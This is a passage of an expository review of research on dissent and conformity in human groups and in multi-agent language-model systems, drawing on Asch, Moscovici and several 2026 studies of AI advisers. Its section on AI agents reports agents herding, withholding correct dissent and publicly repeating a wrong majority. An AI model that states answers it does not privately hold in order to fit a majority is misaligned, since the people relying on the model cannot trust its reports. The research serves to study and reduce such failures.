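So far, all errors have counted equally. But leaving a wrong recommendation in place may be worse than rejecting a correct one, for instance when the recommender has rated a dangerous product safe. If it is *k* times as bad, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *k*. The table shows the accuracy above which copying is better (calculated for this reference).

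| Private accuracy *q* | Equal costs | Uncorrected error twice as costly | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 81.8% | 91.8% | 95.7% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 91.6% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 97.0% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

If rejecting good advice is the more serious mistake, *k* is less than one and the required accuracy falls. It also falls if people's private signals are correlated, because their agreement then corrects fewer errors. If people are 70% accurate and both mistakes are equally serious, the required accuracy drops from 84.5% towards 70% as people's errors become identical.

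The better a group uses its members' knowledge, the more accurate a recommender should be before the group copies it. In a very long line with 10% independents, for example, about 97% of choices are eventually right, so having everyone copy the recommender would help only if it were right more often than that. A group that knows all its members' signals and weighs them correctly never gains by ignoring those signals.

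### Several algorithms or one better one?

Instead of relying on human dissent, an organisation could give different people different recommenders. Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when everyone making a certain kind of decision uses the same algorithm, and polyculture when they use several. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the main objections to monoculture, mostly with examples from hiring. They reject several but accept that monoculture can waste information.

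They draw on two earlier models. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each choose between a private algorithm and a more accurate public one that both can use. Both firms may prefer the public algorithm even though they would hire better people overall with their private ones. In Peng and Garg's model, many firms use independent algorithms of equal accuracy. As the number of firms grows, the market becomes almost certain to hire only the best candidates, provided that extreme errors are rare enough. If all the firms use the same imperfect algorithm, the market keeps making the same mistakes.

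Hedden and Raghavan reply that real algorithms make correlated errors, which reduces the advantage of using several algorithms instead of one. Competition also limits the damage from monoculture, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. And a designer could combine several algorithms into an ensemble. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, an ensemble that averaged all the firms' estimates hired the best people. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did clearly worse.

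On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote among three algorithms that are each 80% accurate is right 89.6% of the time if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, this falls to between about 83% and 86% under the two patterns of sharing described for the ten reviewers. A single algorithm with 87% accuracy would then be more accurate than the vote. The results from Kohli's panel are consistent with this: on two further sets of questions, the best model was more accurate than the majority of nine.

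An ensemble may be hard to build because each firm may have its own data, and Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that collecting it all in one place might not be worthwhile. An ensemble is also still a shared recommender, though it makes fewer errors than its parts.

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning over time perhaps the most compelling. In another simulation, 1,000 people choose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, and each picks the option with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, an early run of bad luck can make people permanently abandon the better option. Separate groups that see only their own records are less likely to all make this mistake, and together they identify the better option more reliably.

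A single algorithm could avoid the problem by sometimes recommending options it has little data on. But few users would choose an option that looks worse now for the benefit of later users. Separate sources provide some of this exploration without requiring that sacrifice.

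## Do people follow wrong advice less when someone dissents?

People are more likely to keep a correct answer despite wrong advice when they see someone else reject the advice too. But they also become less likely to accept correct advice, so dissent makes them more independent but not necessarily more accurate. In the models of voting and sequential choice, dissent matters only as evidence about the question. In experiments, it also supports people who already disagree, which can help even when the dissenter is wrong.

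### Asch's partner and Moscovici's minority

Around 1950, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked college students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each student sat in a group whose other members secretly worked for Asch. They answered aloud before the student did, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Students who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. Students in the groups gave the majority's wrong answer on 37% of those 12 trials on average, although about a quarter never did.

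Asch then told one of the others to answer correctly. Students with such a partner made about a quarter as many errors as those who faced a unanimous group. In another version, the lone dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's, and errors still fell to 9%. This dissenter offered no evidence for the right answer, so much of the effect must have come from breaking the unanimity. When a partner joined the majority after six trials, students went back to making about as many errors as those who had faced a unanimous group throughout.

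Later work supports both findings. Rod Bond and Peter Smith reviewed 133 experiments of this type in 1996 and found that people did conform, though conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s. In a 2023 replication with 210 participants, Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader measured an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid participants for correct answers. Their majorities were unanimous, so the study confirms the pressure to conform but did not test the effect of a partner. In 1971, Vernon Allen and John Levine found that a partner reduced conformity even when he wore thick glasses and plainly could not see the display well, though he reduced it less than a partner with good eyesight did.

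Serge Moscovici and two colleagues reversed the design in 1969 by putting two confederates in groups of six and having them call blue slides green. When the two said "green" every time, the other four members said it on about 8% of trials, and about a third of them said it at least once. When the two said "green" on only two thirds of the slides, the others said it on about 1% of trials. A 1994 review by Wendy Wood and colleagues also found that consistent minorities are more persuasive, and that people often move towards a minority in private more than they admit in public. Moscovici also claimed that a minority can change the colour people actually see, but later attempts to replicate this have had mixed results.

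Moscovici's minority was wrong, so consistency can spread mistakes as well as correct them. Participants in both experiments could see the right answer for themselves, whereas people judging a news story or a medical scan usually can't, and so have good reason to take other opinions seriously.

### One dissenting AI among three

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied dissent on this harder kind of question. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing platform and asked each to make 50 predictions. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again. They answered once, read the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. Their first answers were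 right about 64% of the time.

Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple statistical model, and was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. A language model put each tree's reasons into words. The advisers disagreed because they were trained on different samples of the data, and none had the role of devil's advocate.

The table covers the 89 people who saw three advisers. It includes only cases where a participant's first answer conflicted with the advisers' majority.

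| Task | Kept a correct answer: advisers unanimous | Kept a correct answer: one adviser dissented | Adopted correct advice: advisers unanimous | Adopted correct advice: one adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

In all three tasks, dissent protected people from a wrong majority but also took away the benefit of a correct one. This is partly because, on a yes-or-no question, an adviser who dissents automatically sides with any participant who disagreed with the majority. Every participant in the "one adviser dissented" columns therefore had an ally, whether they were right or wrong.

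The two effects roughly cancelled out. When participants had initially disagreed with a unanimous panel, their final answers were right 57% of the time for income, 53% for reoffending and 57% for dating. When one adviser dissented, the figures were 51%, 47% and 48%.

If dissent alone caused the changes in the table, it would improve final answers only when the majority was wrong in more than 53% of its conflicts with participants for income, 41% for reoffending and 40% for dating. If their errors were independent, a two-to-one majority of such advisers would be wrong in about 43% of these conflicts, which is close to break-even (calculated for this reference).

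But dissent may not have caused all of the change, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign the splits at random. Advisers tend to disagree on difficult cases, where people may behave differently anyway. Participants' confidence before they saw any advice gives a rough check. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants were less confident about the cases that later split the advisers than about the others in the income task (3.47 against 3.90) and the dating task (3.58 against 3.86), which suggests that those cases looked harder. In the reoffending task, confidence was about the same (3.69 against 3.66), yet participants reacted to dissent much as they did in the other two. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

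The retention figures for unanimous panels are also imprecise. Three advisers are rarely all wrong, so many participants probably saw only a few such cases, and individual rates varied widely.

In every task, people also became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after split advice. Some of this adjustment is sensible, since a unanimous panel is more reliable than a divided one.

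### How much should a split panel count?

When advisers are equally accurate and make independent errors, the strength of their combined evidence depends only on the margin of the vote. A four-to-one majority is therefore as strong evidence as three unanimous advisers, and a three-to-two majority is as strong as a single adviser. The table compares the strength of each majority, calculated for this report, with how often participants gave up their own answer for the majority's.

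| Split among advisers | Odds that the majority is right | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 69 to 1 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 3–0 | 12.7 to 1 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 12.7 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 2–1 | 2.3 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 2.3 to 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Participants responded to the margin and also seem to have responded to the dissent itself. In every task, they followed a 4–1 majority less often than a 3–0 majority, and a 3–2 majority less often than a 2–1 majority, although the evidence was nominally the same. The comparison is only suggestive, because the people who saw three advisers were not the same people who saw five. The pattern fits Asch's finding that a dissenter has an effect beyond the information they supply.

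A single dissenter's protective effect is less certain with five advisers than with three. People kept a correct income prediction 20% of the time against five unanimous advisers, 51% when one dissented and 68% when two did. Only the difference between no dissenters and two was statistically reliable, and the other two tasks showed no reliable difference. Dissent more clearly reduced the use of correct advice. In the reoffending task, one dissenter reduced the adoption of correct majority advice from 68% to 35%.

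Final answers were still more accurate than first answers in all three tasks when the panel split 4–1, but in none of them when it split 3–2. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion and information overload. That may be right, but a 3–2 majority was also not much more accurate than people were on their own. Under the independence assumption, always following it would have made people right 70% of the time, only six percentage points above the average accuracy of their first answers, compared with about 93% for a 4–1 majority.

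This may help explain why adding advisers did not keep improving results. People with three advisers did better than people with one on income (74% against 71%) and dating (68% against 64%), but not reliably on reoffending. People with five advisers did not do reliably better than people with one on any task. In a further comparison, three advisers with faces, names and a conversational tone had the same effect on accuracy and reliance as three plain ones.

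### When disagreement becomes routine

Dissent works as a warning only if it is more common when the majority is wrong. In a panel of three independent advisers, each 70% accurate, at least one dissents 88% of the time when the majority is wrong and 56% of the time when it is right. With eleven advisers, the figures are practically 100% and 98%, so the mere presence of dissent is almost no help in identifying a wrong majority (figures calculated for this reference).

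Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out how quickly disagreement becomes unavoidable. They call a panel visibly split when at least two advisers stand on each side, since a lone dissent may just be one adviser's slip. For *n* independent advisers who are each right with probability *q*, the chance of such a split is

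1 − *q*^*n* − (1 − *q*)^*n* − *nq*^(*n* − 1)(1 − *q*) − *nq*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1).

The four subtracted terms are the chances that all the advisers are right, that all are wrong, that exactly one is wrong and that exactly one is right. All four shrink towards zero as the panel grows. With twenty advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is almost always right, yet there are still at least two advisers on each side on about 61% of questions. The eleven reviewers with 70% accuracy, whose majority is right on 92% of questions, would split this way on 89% (calculated from the formula).

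Larger panels are therefore both more reliable and more visibly divided. Which of these changes happens faster depends on the advisers' accuracy, *q*. Each additional adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(*q*(1 − *q*)) and the chance of a nearly unanimous panel by roughly *q*. The two factors are equal when *q* is 80%. If advisers are less accurate than that, a visible split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as the panel grows, at 14 advisers with 70% accuracy and at six with 60%. If they are right at least 80% of the time, this never happens.

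A panel's majority can be correct even when the panel is split, so frequent disagreement at these panel sizes doesn't mean the majority is failing. But people who see constant disagreement may distrust a good majority or stop paying attention to dissent. The size of the margin is still useful, and a display that reports only "the advisers disagree" omits it. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

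In a large panel, a lack of dissent can be a better warning than dissent. Eleven independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time would agree unanimously on only about 2% of questions. If a real panel like this is unanimous on most of a set of difficult questions, its members probably share a source. Sasahara and colleagues call this lack of disagreement a "dissent deficit". Easy questions and differences in members' ability also reduce disagreement, so a deficit doesn't always mean that members share a source.

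The results are mathematical, and how people respond to routine disagreement is still unknown. The closest evidence comes from the experiment with five advisers. When the advisers split 3–2, people's confidence fell or stayed the same, and their answers did not improve.

### Does it matter who dissents?

Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people follow others because those others may know something, from normative influence, where people follow because they want to fit in or because they give certain people's opinions extra weight. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* by telling participants exactly how accurate every source was.

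In the first experiment, 60 people played an assistant physician who had to choose between two diagnoses. They saw one symptom, which was their private signal, and the opinions of one to three clinicians, some human and some AI. Each source was right two thirds of the time. Zhong and colleagues used participants' stated confidence to estimate how much weight they gave each source, with 1 as the correct weight. Participants gave the symptom a weight of 1.41, a human clinician 1.00 and an AI clinician 0.87.

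At these weights, three AI clinicians who agree outweigh a contrary symptom. If one of the three dissents, the majority's margin of one clinician no longer outweighs the symptom, and the average participant follows the symptom instead (calculated for this reference). One dissent is therefore enough to stop the average participant from following a small AI majority. This is partly because people overrate what they have seen for themselves, since a perfect reasoner would see a tie in that case.

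Zhong and colleagues interpret the extra weight participants gave to human clinicians as normative influence. They acknowledge that participants may instead have given it because they did not fully believe the AI was as accurate as the humans. The clinicians were also only pictures in a medical record, so the experiment had none of the face-to-face pressure of Asch's groups.

In the second experiment, three human clinicians disagreed with one AI clinician, or three AI clinicians disagreed with one human. The 50 participants could see each clinician's accuracy, which ranged from just above chance to nearly perfect. They followed the majority 75% of the time when its members were more accurate than the dissenter. When the dissenter was more accurate, they followed a human majority only about 32% of the time and an AI majority 31% of the time. When people can see how accurate each adviser is,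 they evidently consider accuracy as well as the size of the majority.

Participants still struggled to combine the number of sources with their accuracy. When the evidence made one diagnosis 99% likely, they chose it only 68% of the time. All sources had less influence than in the first experiment, and participants no longer preferred human advice. Labelling a dissenter's accuracy can therefore help people recognise an expert, but it also makes the display harder to use.

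Experienced people can learn which dissenter to trust without such labels. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 expert trivia players competing in teams that each had two AI advisers. On questions that allowed discussion, each team gave its own answer, saw the two AI answers and then chose a final answer. The teams were right 43% of the time on their own and 82% of the time after seeing the AI answers.

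When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one of them was right. Teams did worst when one AI repeated their own mistake, failing to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Like Asch's students, they held on to their view more firmly when they had support, but here that support made them less likely to correct a mistake.

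Agreement between the AIs could also mislead teams. They abandoned a correct answer only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. When the AIs disagreed, teams' success rate at telling which one was right rose from 27% to 75% during the tournament. Teams had seen how the AIs performed in earlier rounds, which crowd workers in most experiments on AI advice have little chance to do. The study is observational, so harder questions may again explain part of the difference between agreement and disagreement.

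### Groups that talk before they decide

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that discussion suppressed doubts about wrong recommendations. The experiment compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three people who discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed. Both the individuals and the groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from COMPAS, an algorithm that several American states have used for this purpose. COMPAS was right on 57% of the cases in the experiment.

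Groups agreed with the algorithm on 73% of cases, compared with 60% for individuals. In terms of preservation and correction, they did as follows.

| | Preservation (right when the algorithm was right) | Correction (right when the algorithm was wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 63% | 47% |
| Groups | 76% | 32% |

The gain and the loss nearly offset each other. Groups were right 57.8% of the time and individuals 55.3%, which is not a reliable difference.

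Majority voting tends to amplify whatever most members already favour, but this explains little of the shift. If three such individuals had voted independently, their majority would have followed wrong advice 54% of the time (calculated for this reference). The groups followed it 68% of the time, so something in the discussion must have added to the algorithm's influence. One possible reason, based on the chat logs, is that some groups that could not agree used the algorithm as a tiebreaker. One member proposed to "just go with the machine". Dissent within a group can therefore lead it to follow the algorithm. This is especially likely in groups of two, where any disagreement is a tie, and nearly half of the groups were that size.

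Two other findings are more favourable to groups. When groups rejected wrong advice, they were more confident in their decision than individuals were. Groups whose members had different approaches to the cases also relied on the algorithm less than groups of like-minded people, but again without being more accurate.

Differences of opinion can also lead people's views to converge. In *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds*, Navajas, Armand and colleagues (2022) asked 650 students in Buenos Aires to estimate the prices of eight paintings. The students then discussed four of the paintings in groups of five, tried to agree on a price for each, and revised their private estimates. Groups with more varied opinions at the start converged more strongly, with a correlation of 0.33 across the 114 groups analyzed. The correlation was reliably weaker in a comparison without discussion.

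Groups whose members' estimates differ widely have more room to converge, and estimates that are extreme by chance tend to be less extreme when people estimate again. To guard against both problems, Navajas and colleagues measured convergence proportionally and measured diversity on the four paintings that the group did not discuss. But they also excluded 13 groups that failed to agree on every price. If these groups had strong differences and did not converge, excluding them would make the correlation between diversity and convergence look stronger than it is.

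The result makes sense if people treat variety as a sign of independence. Five similar estimates may all come from the same source, so they give a member little reason to reconsider, whereas five very different ones probably contain separate information, which makes it sensible to move towards their average. Navajas and colleagues measured how far opinions converged, but did not test whether diverse groups converged on worse prices. Their groups also had no recommender and no clear majority. The result therefore doesn't contradict Asch's finding that one dissenter can make people less likely to follow an otherwise unanimous group. A wide spread of opinions leaves uncertain people with nobody obvious to follow and more reason to compromise.

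Members who are sure of the right answer can move a group towards it without speaking. In *Best-of-n decision making by human groups* (Coucke, Dorigo and colleagues, 2026), groups of seven to ten students steered identical vehicles around a virtual arena and had 100 seconds to gather on the largest of four sites. They could communicate only by moving, and they earned a reward only if everybody ended up on the correct site. In some trials, two members saw an arrow over that site. The others did not know who had seen it, or even that anyone had.

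Groups with two informed members succeeded in 98% of trials, however similar the sites were in size. They also decided faster than groups that had the same view of the arena but no informed members. The informed pair moved away from the crowd more readily than the others did. One left the correct site, approached the majority at a wrong one and then drove back, after which the others gradually followed. The majority also kept relying on what they saw themselves, since decisions still took longer when the sites were hard to tell apart.

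Two people in such a group were far more persuasive than Moscovici's two confederates, who rarely convinced anyone that blue was green. The pair had an advantage because the others could partly check their claim and everyone gained by agreeing on the truth. They had also seen the correct answer, so their private signals were perfect. An independent reviewer who is right 70% of the time would sometimes push the group just as hard toward the wrong site, and the experiment did not test how often a group would follow.

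## Does dissent correct errors in groups of AI agents?

Dissent corrects some errors in groups of AI agents, but agents often give up a correct minority view, and groups that start with a correct majority can still end up wrong. Most agents in these experiments are language models that answer the same question or work on parts of one task and can read some of each other's output. Many experiments use copies of a single model, so the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

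In these experiments, a one-sided briefing, the answers of other agents, or a bias of the model itself misleads the agents. A recommender's error could spread through a group in similar ways, but the evidence is indirect because none of the experiments gives agents verdicts from a recommender that is usually right and sometimes wrong.

### How strongly do agents follow each other?

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published Music Lab, an experiment in which people listened to unknown songs from a list of 48 and downloaded the ones they liked. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, early favourites increased their lead, and different songs became the most popular in different groups. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for 13 language models.

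Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and favourite kinds of music. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics, and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this without any information about other agents' choices. Another 16 groups of 720 agents chose one after another and saw how many recommendations each song had so far. Half of these groups saw the titles in random order ("weak influence"), and the other half saw the most recommended songs first ("strong influence"). The counts started at zero, so any shift away from independent judgement came from other agents.

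The main measure of herding was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a group's recommendations and those of the independent agents. It is the sum, over all songs, of each song's share of the group's recommendations multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between that share and the song's share among independent agents. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. On average, the agents' divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab under weak influence and about four times under strong influence.

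These ratios make the difference in choices look larger than it is, because divergence grows faster than the shift in choices. If independent agents divide evenly between two songs, a 60–40 split gives a divergence of 0.020 and an 80–20 split gives 0.193. The second shift is three times as large as the first, but its divergence is nearly ten times as large (calculated for this reference).

The agents were also slow to return to their independent tastes. In 15 of 16 Music Lab groups, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier downloads did. Among the agents, the match improved in some groups and got worse in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. In all 13 models under strong influence and in 12 under weak influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did.

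Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures only as a qualitative benchmark, because the two experiments differed in more than their participants. People heard the songs, chose how many to sample, and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics, always sampled four songs, and made recommendations. Such differences can matter, since agents herded less when they could sample 12 songs instead of four. A fair comparison would need people to do the agents' version of the task.

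Some models also came close to the human results or did better. Under strong influence, outcomes varied slightly less between groups of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents than between the human groups. Models that reason before answering generally herded less than models that don't, and models with higher scores on a general capability index also tended to herd less.

Songs have no correct answer, so the experiment measures how far agents drift from their independent judgement, not how often they are wrong. Where answers can be wrong, peers seem to do more harm than good. Hashemi and colleagues cite work by Qu, Fu and Hu in which peers who agreed on a wrong answer did more to make models abandon correct answers than peers who agreed on the correct answer did to make them fix wrong ones.

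### When withheld dissent locks in an error

An agent that disagrees can correct the others only if it states its disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model a discussion in which agents may keep it to themselves. Each agent has a private answer and a public one, and the others see only the public one. In every round, an agent looks at the public answers of several others. If most of them match its private answer, it states that answer. If most of them differ, one of two things happens:

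- With probability *w*, the agent withholds its dissent and states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer privately as well with probability *i*, which Mansuri and colleagues call internalization.
- Otherwise, the agent states its own answer.

An agent that states its own answer may also reconsider it. The probability that it does so rises as more of the visible answers differ from its own, reaching *u* when all of them differ. If it reconsiders, it arrives at the correct answer with probability *s*.

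Suppose that nearly all the agents are wrong and only a few are right. Each correct agent then faces a wrong majority. Those that withhold their dissent may lose the correct answer, which reduces the correct minority by *wi* per member in each round. Those that speak make wrong agents reconsider, and each correct statement wins over *us* of them on average. But the speakers also see that everybody disagrees, and a share *u*(1 − *s*) of them switch to the wrong answer. The net gain per speaker is

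*g* = *us* − *u*(1 − *s*) = *u*(2*s* − 1).

The correct minority grows if (1 − *w*)*g* is greater than *wi*. This is the case when the rate of withholding is below a critical value,

*w*\* = *g* / (*g* + *i*).

In an example from Mansuri and colleagues, *u* is 1, *s* is 0.8 and *i* is 0.5, which gives a net gain of 0.6 and a critical rate of about 55%. If agents withhold their dissent 30% of the time, a small correct minority grows by about 18% per round. If they withhold it 80% of the time, the minority shrinks by about 23% per round (both calculated for this reference from the model's equations).

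If *i* is zero, the critical rate is 100%. An agent that repeats the majority's answer without adopting it still has the correct answer and may state it in a later round. Withholding therefore makes an error permanent only if agents adopt the answers they repeat, or if no agent ever states its own answer. In the line of reviewers, by contrast, each person chooses only once, so an unused private signal is lost immediately.

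Speaking up doesn't help if reconsidering is no better than tossing a coin, because *s* is then at most one half, *g* is zero or negative, and a small correct minority can't grow even if every agent states its private answer. The threshold also disappears if each agent sees only one other, because a single correct statement is then the entire majority its reader sees.

### A hiring panel with a misleading briefing

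Mansuri and colleagues tested these predictions on nine language models. In their main task, five agents form a hiring panel and have to recommend the candidate with more positive findings. All five read the same briefing, which lists three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each agent also has private findings. Together, the shared and private findings favour the stronger candidate, but at most three of the agents have enough of them to see this at the outset, so the rest start with the wrong answer.

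Like a recommender that gives wrong advice, the briefing pushes everyone towards the same mistake, which the visible majority then repeats. But the briefing contains evidence that agents can count and weigh against their own, whereas the reviewers in the earlier examples saw only a verdict.

In each of the three rounds of discussion, an agent gave a public answer and could reveal one of its private findings. It also answered the same question in a separate query, after being told that nobody on the panel would see the response. The researchers treated this response as the private answer, without assuming that it shows what a model believes.

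Across 45 combinations of model, instructions and reasoning setting, the further the rate of withholding was above its critical value, the less discussion improved the majority's answer. Agents withheld more when told to value team cohesion, and less when told to be honest and that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement.

The researchers changed the public answers of four models to test whether withholding dissent itself reduces the benefit of discussion. Replacing every public answer with the majority's answer removed nearly all the gain from discussion. Replacing each public answer with the agent's private answer increased the gain only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models almost always gave the same answer in public as in private, so they had almost no hidden dissent to reveal.

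Models that reason before answering often stated their dissent, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily. All six models tested both ways benefited more from discussion when reasoning was switched off or, in one case, reduced to its lowest setting. This seems to conflict with the song experiment, where reasoning models herded less. The hiring experiment is better evidence about reasoning itself, because it compares each model with itself at different reasoning settings. The tasks also differ. An agent that carefully counts the findings presented to it will reach the wrong answer if most of them are misleading.

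The logs support this explanation. When a reasoning model switched to the majority's answer, the findings revealed so far usually favoured that answer, and so did the model's private response. Much of what the researchers count as withholding may therefore be agents being persuaded by incomplete evidence. Reasoning models mainly revealed findings that supported their own current answer. GPT-4o-mini agents, though weaker, revealed more of the decisive findings and gained more from discussion.

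It is less clear that dissent caused the corrections. In the model, agents reconsider more often when they see more dissent. But Mansuri and colleagues found this pattern in only a minority of settings when they compared the real transcripts with versions in which they had shuffled the dissent. Teams that started with a wrong majority also recovered more often than the model predicts, and they did so when private findings reached the shared evidence. The model doesn't account for this because its agents exchange only answers. A dissenting agent may therefore help mostly by revealing evidence.

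The researchers repeated the experiment on three other sets of questions. In two of them, group puzzles and medical diagnoses, the benefit of discussion again fell as withholding rose above the critical rate. The pattern was unclear in the third, a set of factual questions that required several steps. The estimated critical rate there was always zero, so the model predicted no recovery, yet discussion still helped. One reason is that agents answered in free text, so those that were wrong gave many different answers and no single mistake attracted a large majority.

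### Voting before and after reading other agents' views

Agents can also influence each other without a discussion, by reading each other's assessments before a vote. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked teams of agents to work out what had caused a failure in their own joint task. Each agent reviewed its own behaviour and that of the others, then voted privately on the cause. The researchers compared three versions of this procedure. In the first, agents voted straight after their own review. In the second, they read a summary of all the reviews before voting, and in the third, they could also question each other.

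The researchers applied the procedure to three kinds of team. The first had twelve agents making investment decisions, and the researchers planted a fault in one agent, such as a news analyst inventing a corporate scandal. The second planned robot-assisted walking therapy for fictional children, with faults in the agents, the equipment or a parent's behaviour. The third kind was small teams doing general tasks, taken from 121 recorded failures. The table shows how often the combined vote identified exactly the right cause or causes.

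| Team | Model | Voted after own review | Read all reviews first | Also questioned each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85% | 36% | 67% |
| Investment | GPT-OSS 120B | 83% | 34% | 48% |
| Investment | GPT-OSS 20B | 67% | 54% | 50% |
| Therapy | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63% | 58% | 42% |
| Therapy | GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 45% | 29% |
| Therapy | GPT-OSS 20B | 31% | 32% | 19% |
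| General tasks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | 58% | 58% |
| General tasks | GPT-OSS 120B | 48% | 50% | 54% |
| General tasks | GPT-OSS 20B | 50% | 46% | 50% |

Reading the reviews made the investment teams much less accurate, by up to 49 percentage points. Questioning recovered part of this loss for two of the three models, but it made all the therapy teams less accurate. Accuracy rose slightly in several other cases, mostly on the general tasks, but none of these gains was statistically reliable.

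The large losses came from how agents reacted to a conspicuous but harmless oddity in the investment sessions, a data feed that reported financial results from after the simulated date. Most agents mentioned it in their reviews. When they voted without reading the others' reviews, they usually named only the fault they considered most serious. After reading that many peers had flagged the analyst responsible for the feed, they often added this analyst to their vote. With GPT-OSS 120B, 82% of the votes kept the real culprit but added an innocent component. The innocent analyst then received at least as many accusations as the culprit, and the combined vote often named the analyst instead.

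Peers therefore misled these agents by reporting something true but irrelevant. Unlike members of an information cascade, the agents kept their own suspicion and added the group's to it. Running the task without the faulty data feed would show how much of the loss depends on such a distraction.

On the general tasks, sharing the reviews sometimes improved the individual votes without helping the group much. With GPT-OSS 120B, the share of agents that named exactly the right cause rose from 20% to 36%, but the combined vote gained less than two percentage points because the agents had become much more likely to vote alike, so their mistakes no longer cancelled out. Teams that read reviews and questioned each other still did better than a single outside model in eight of the table's nine rows, and teams that voted after their own reviews did better in all nine.

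Repeated exchange can have a similar effect on much simpler agents. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) simulated four search programs (not language models) looking for a target on a grid. When the programs exchanged detailed estimates at every step, they found the target more often, but they also tended to agree confidently on wrong locations because they counted the same information repeatedly. When each program sent an estimate only after its uncertainty had changed substantially, they sent more than 98% fewer messages and confidently agreed on wrong locations least often.

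### Correct minorities in medical teams

Some AI systems answer medical questions by imitating a hospital case conference. Several agents play specialists and discuss the case, and a final step combines their views. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined 14,400 runs of six such systems on questions with known answers. A language model checked each run for ten kinds of failure without influencing the discussion.

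In 5.1% of all runs, at least one agent gave the correct answer but the team kept an incorrect majority answer. In one case, an agent playing a radiologist noticed that the ventricles in a brain scan were enlarged, but the final answer followed two other agents who had called them normal. The 5.1% is a share of all runs, including those in which no correct minority appeared, so it doesn't show how often teams overrule a correct minority.

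Suppression occurred in less than 4% of the checks when a system first combined the agents' views, but in 17% to 19% in the second and third rounds of discussion. Cases that reach these rounds are probably harder and more contested, so the increase doesn't prove that longer discussions suppress more dissent. The figures are also approximate, since medical experts rejected 48 of 200 failures that the checking model had flagged, across all ten kinds of failure, and found six that it had missed in 200 other instances.

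Besides the majority, agents' roles also misled the systems. In about 29% of the runs, a system accepted a view because of the role of the agent that gave it, without checking the evidence. A lone dissenter can therefore prevail because of its title alone. In one run, two specialists kept their answer about a pelvic scan, but the system adopted the answer of the agent labelled a radiologist.

An early misreading can also mislead a whole team. One agent chose the correct answer about a tissue specimen but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. Later agents relied on this false description, and the team unanimously chose the wrong answer. In 98% of the runs, at least one agent repeated an initial view instead of going back to the evidence.

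### When every agent has the same bias

A dissenter's task is harder when the model is biased toward the wrong answer, because every copy of it shares that bias. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how such a bias competes with conformity. They tested groups of agents using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, one agent saw all the others' current opinions and chose a side.

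Let *m* be the lead of the first opinion as a share of the group, so that *m* is 1 if everyone supports it and −1 if nobody does. In nearly all cases, the log-odds that an agent chose the first opinion were close to

2β(*m* + *b*),

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority and *b* is the model's bias. A bias of 0.2 has the same effect as an additional lead of 20 percentage points.

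A majority on the side that the model disfavours can persist only if β is greater than 1 and the size of the bias is below

√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β)) / β.

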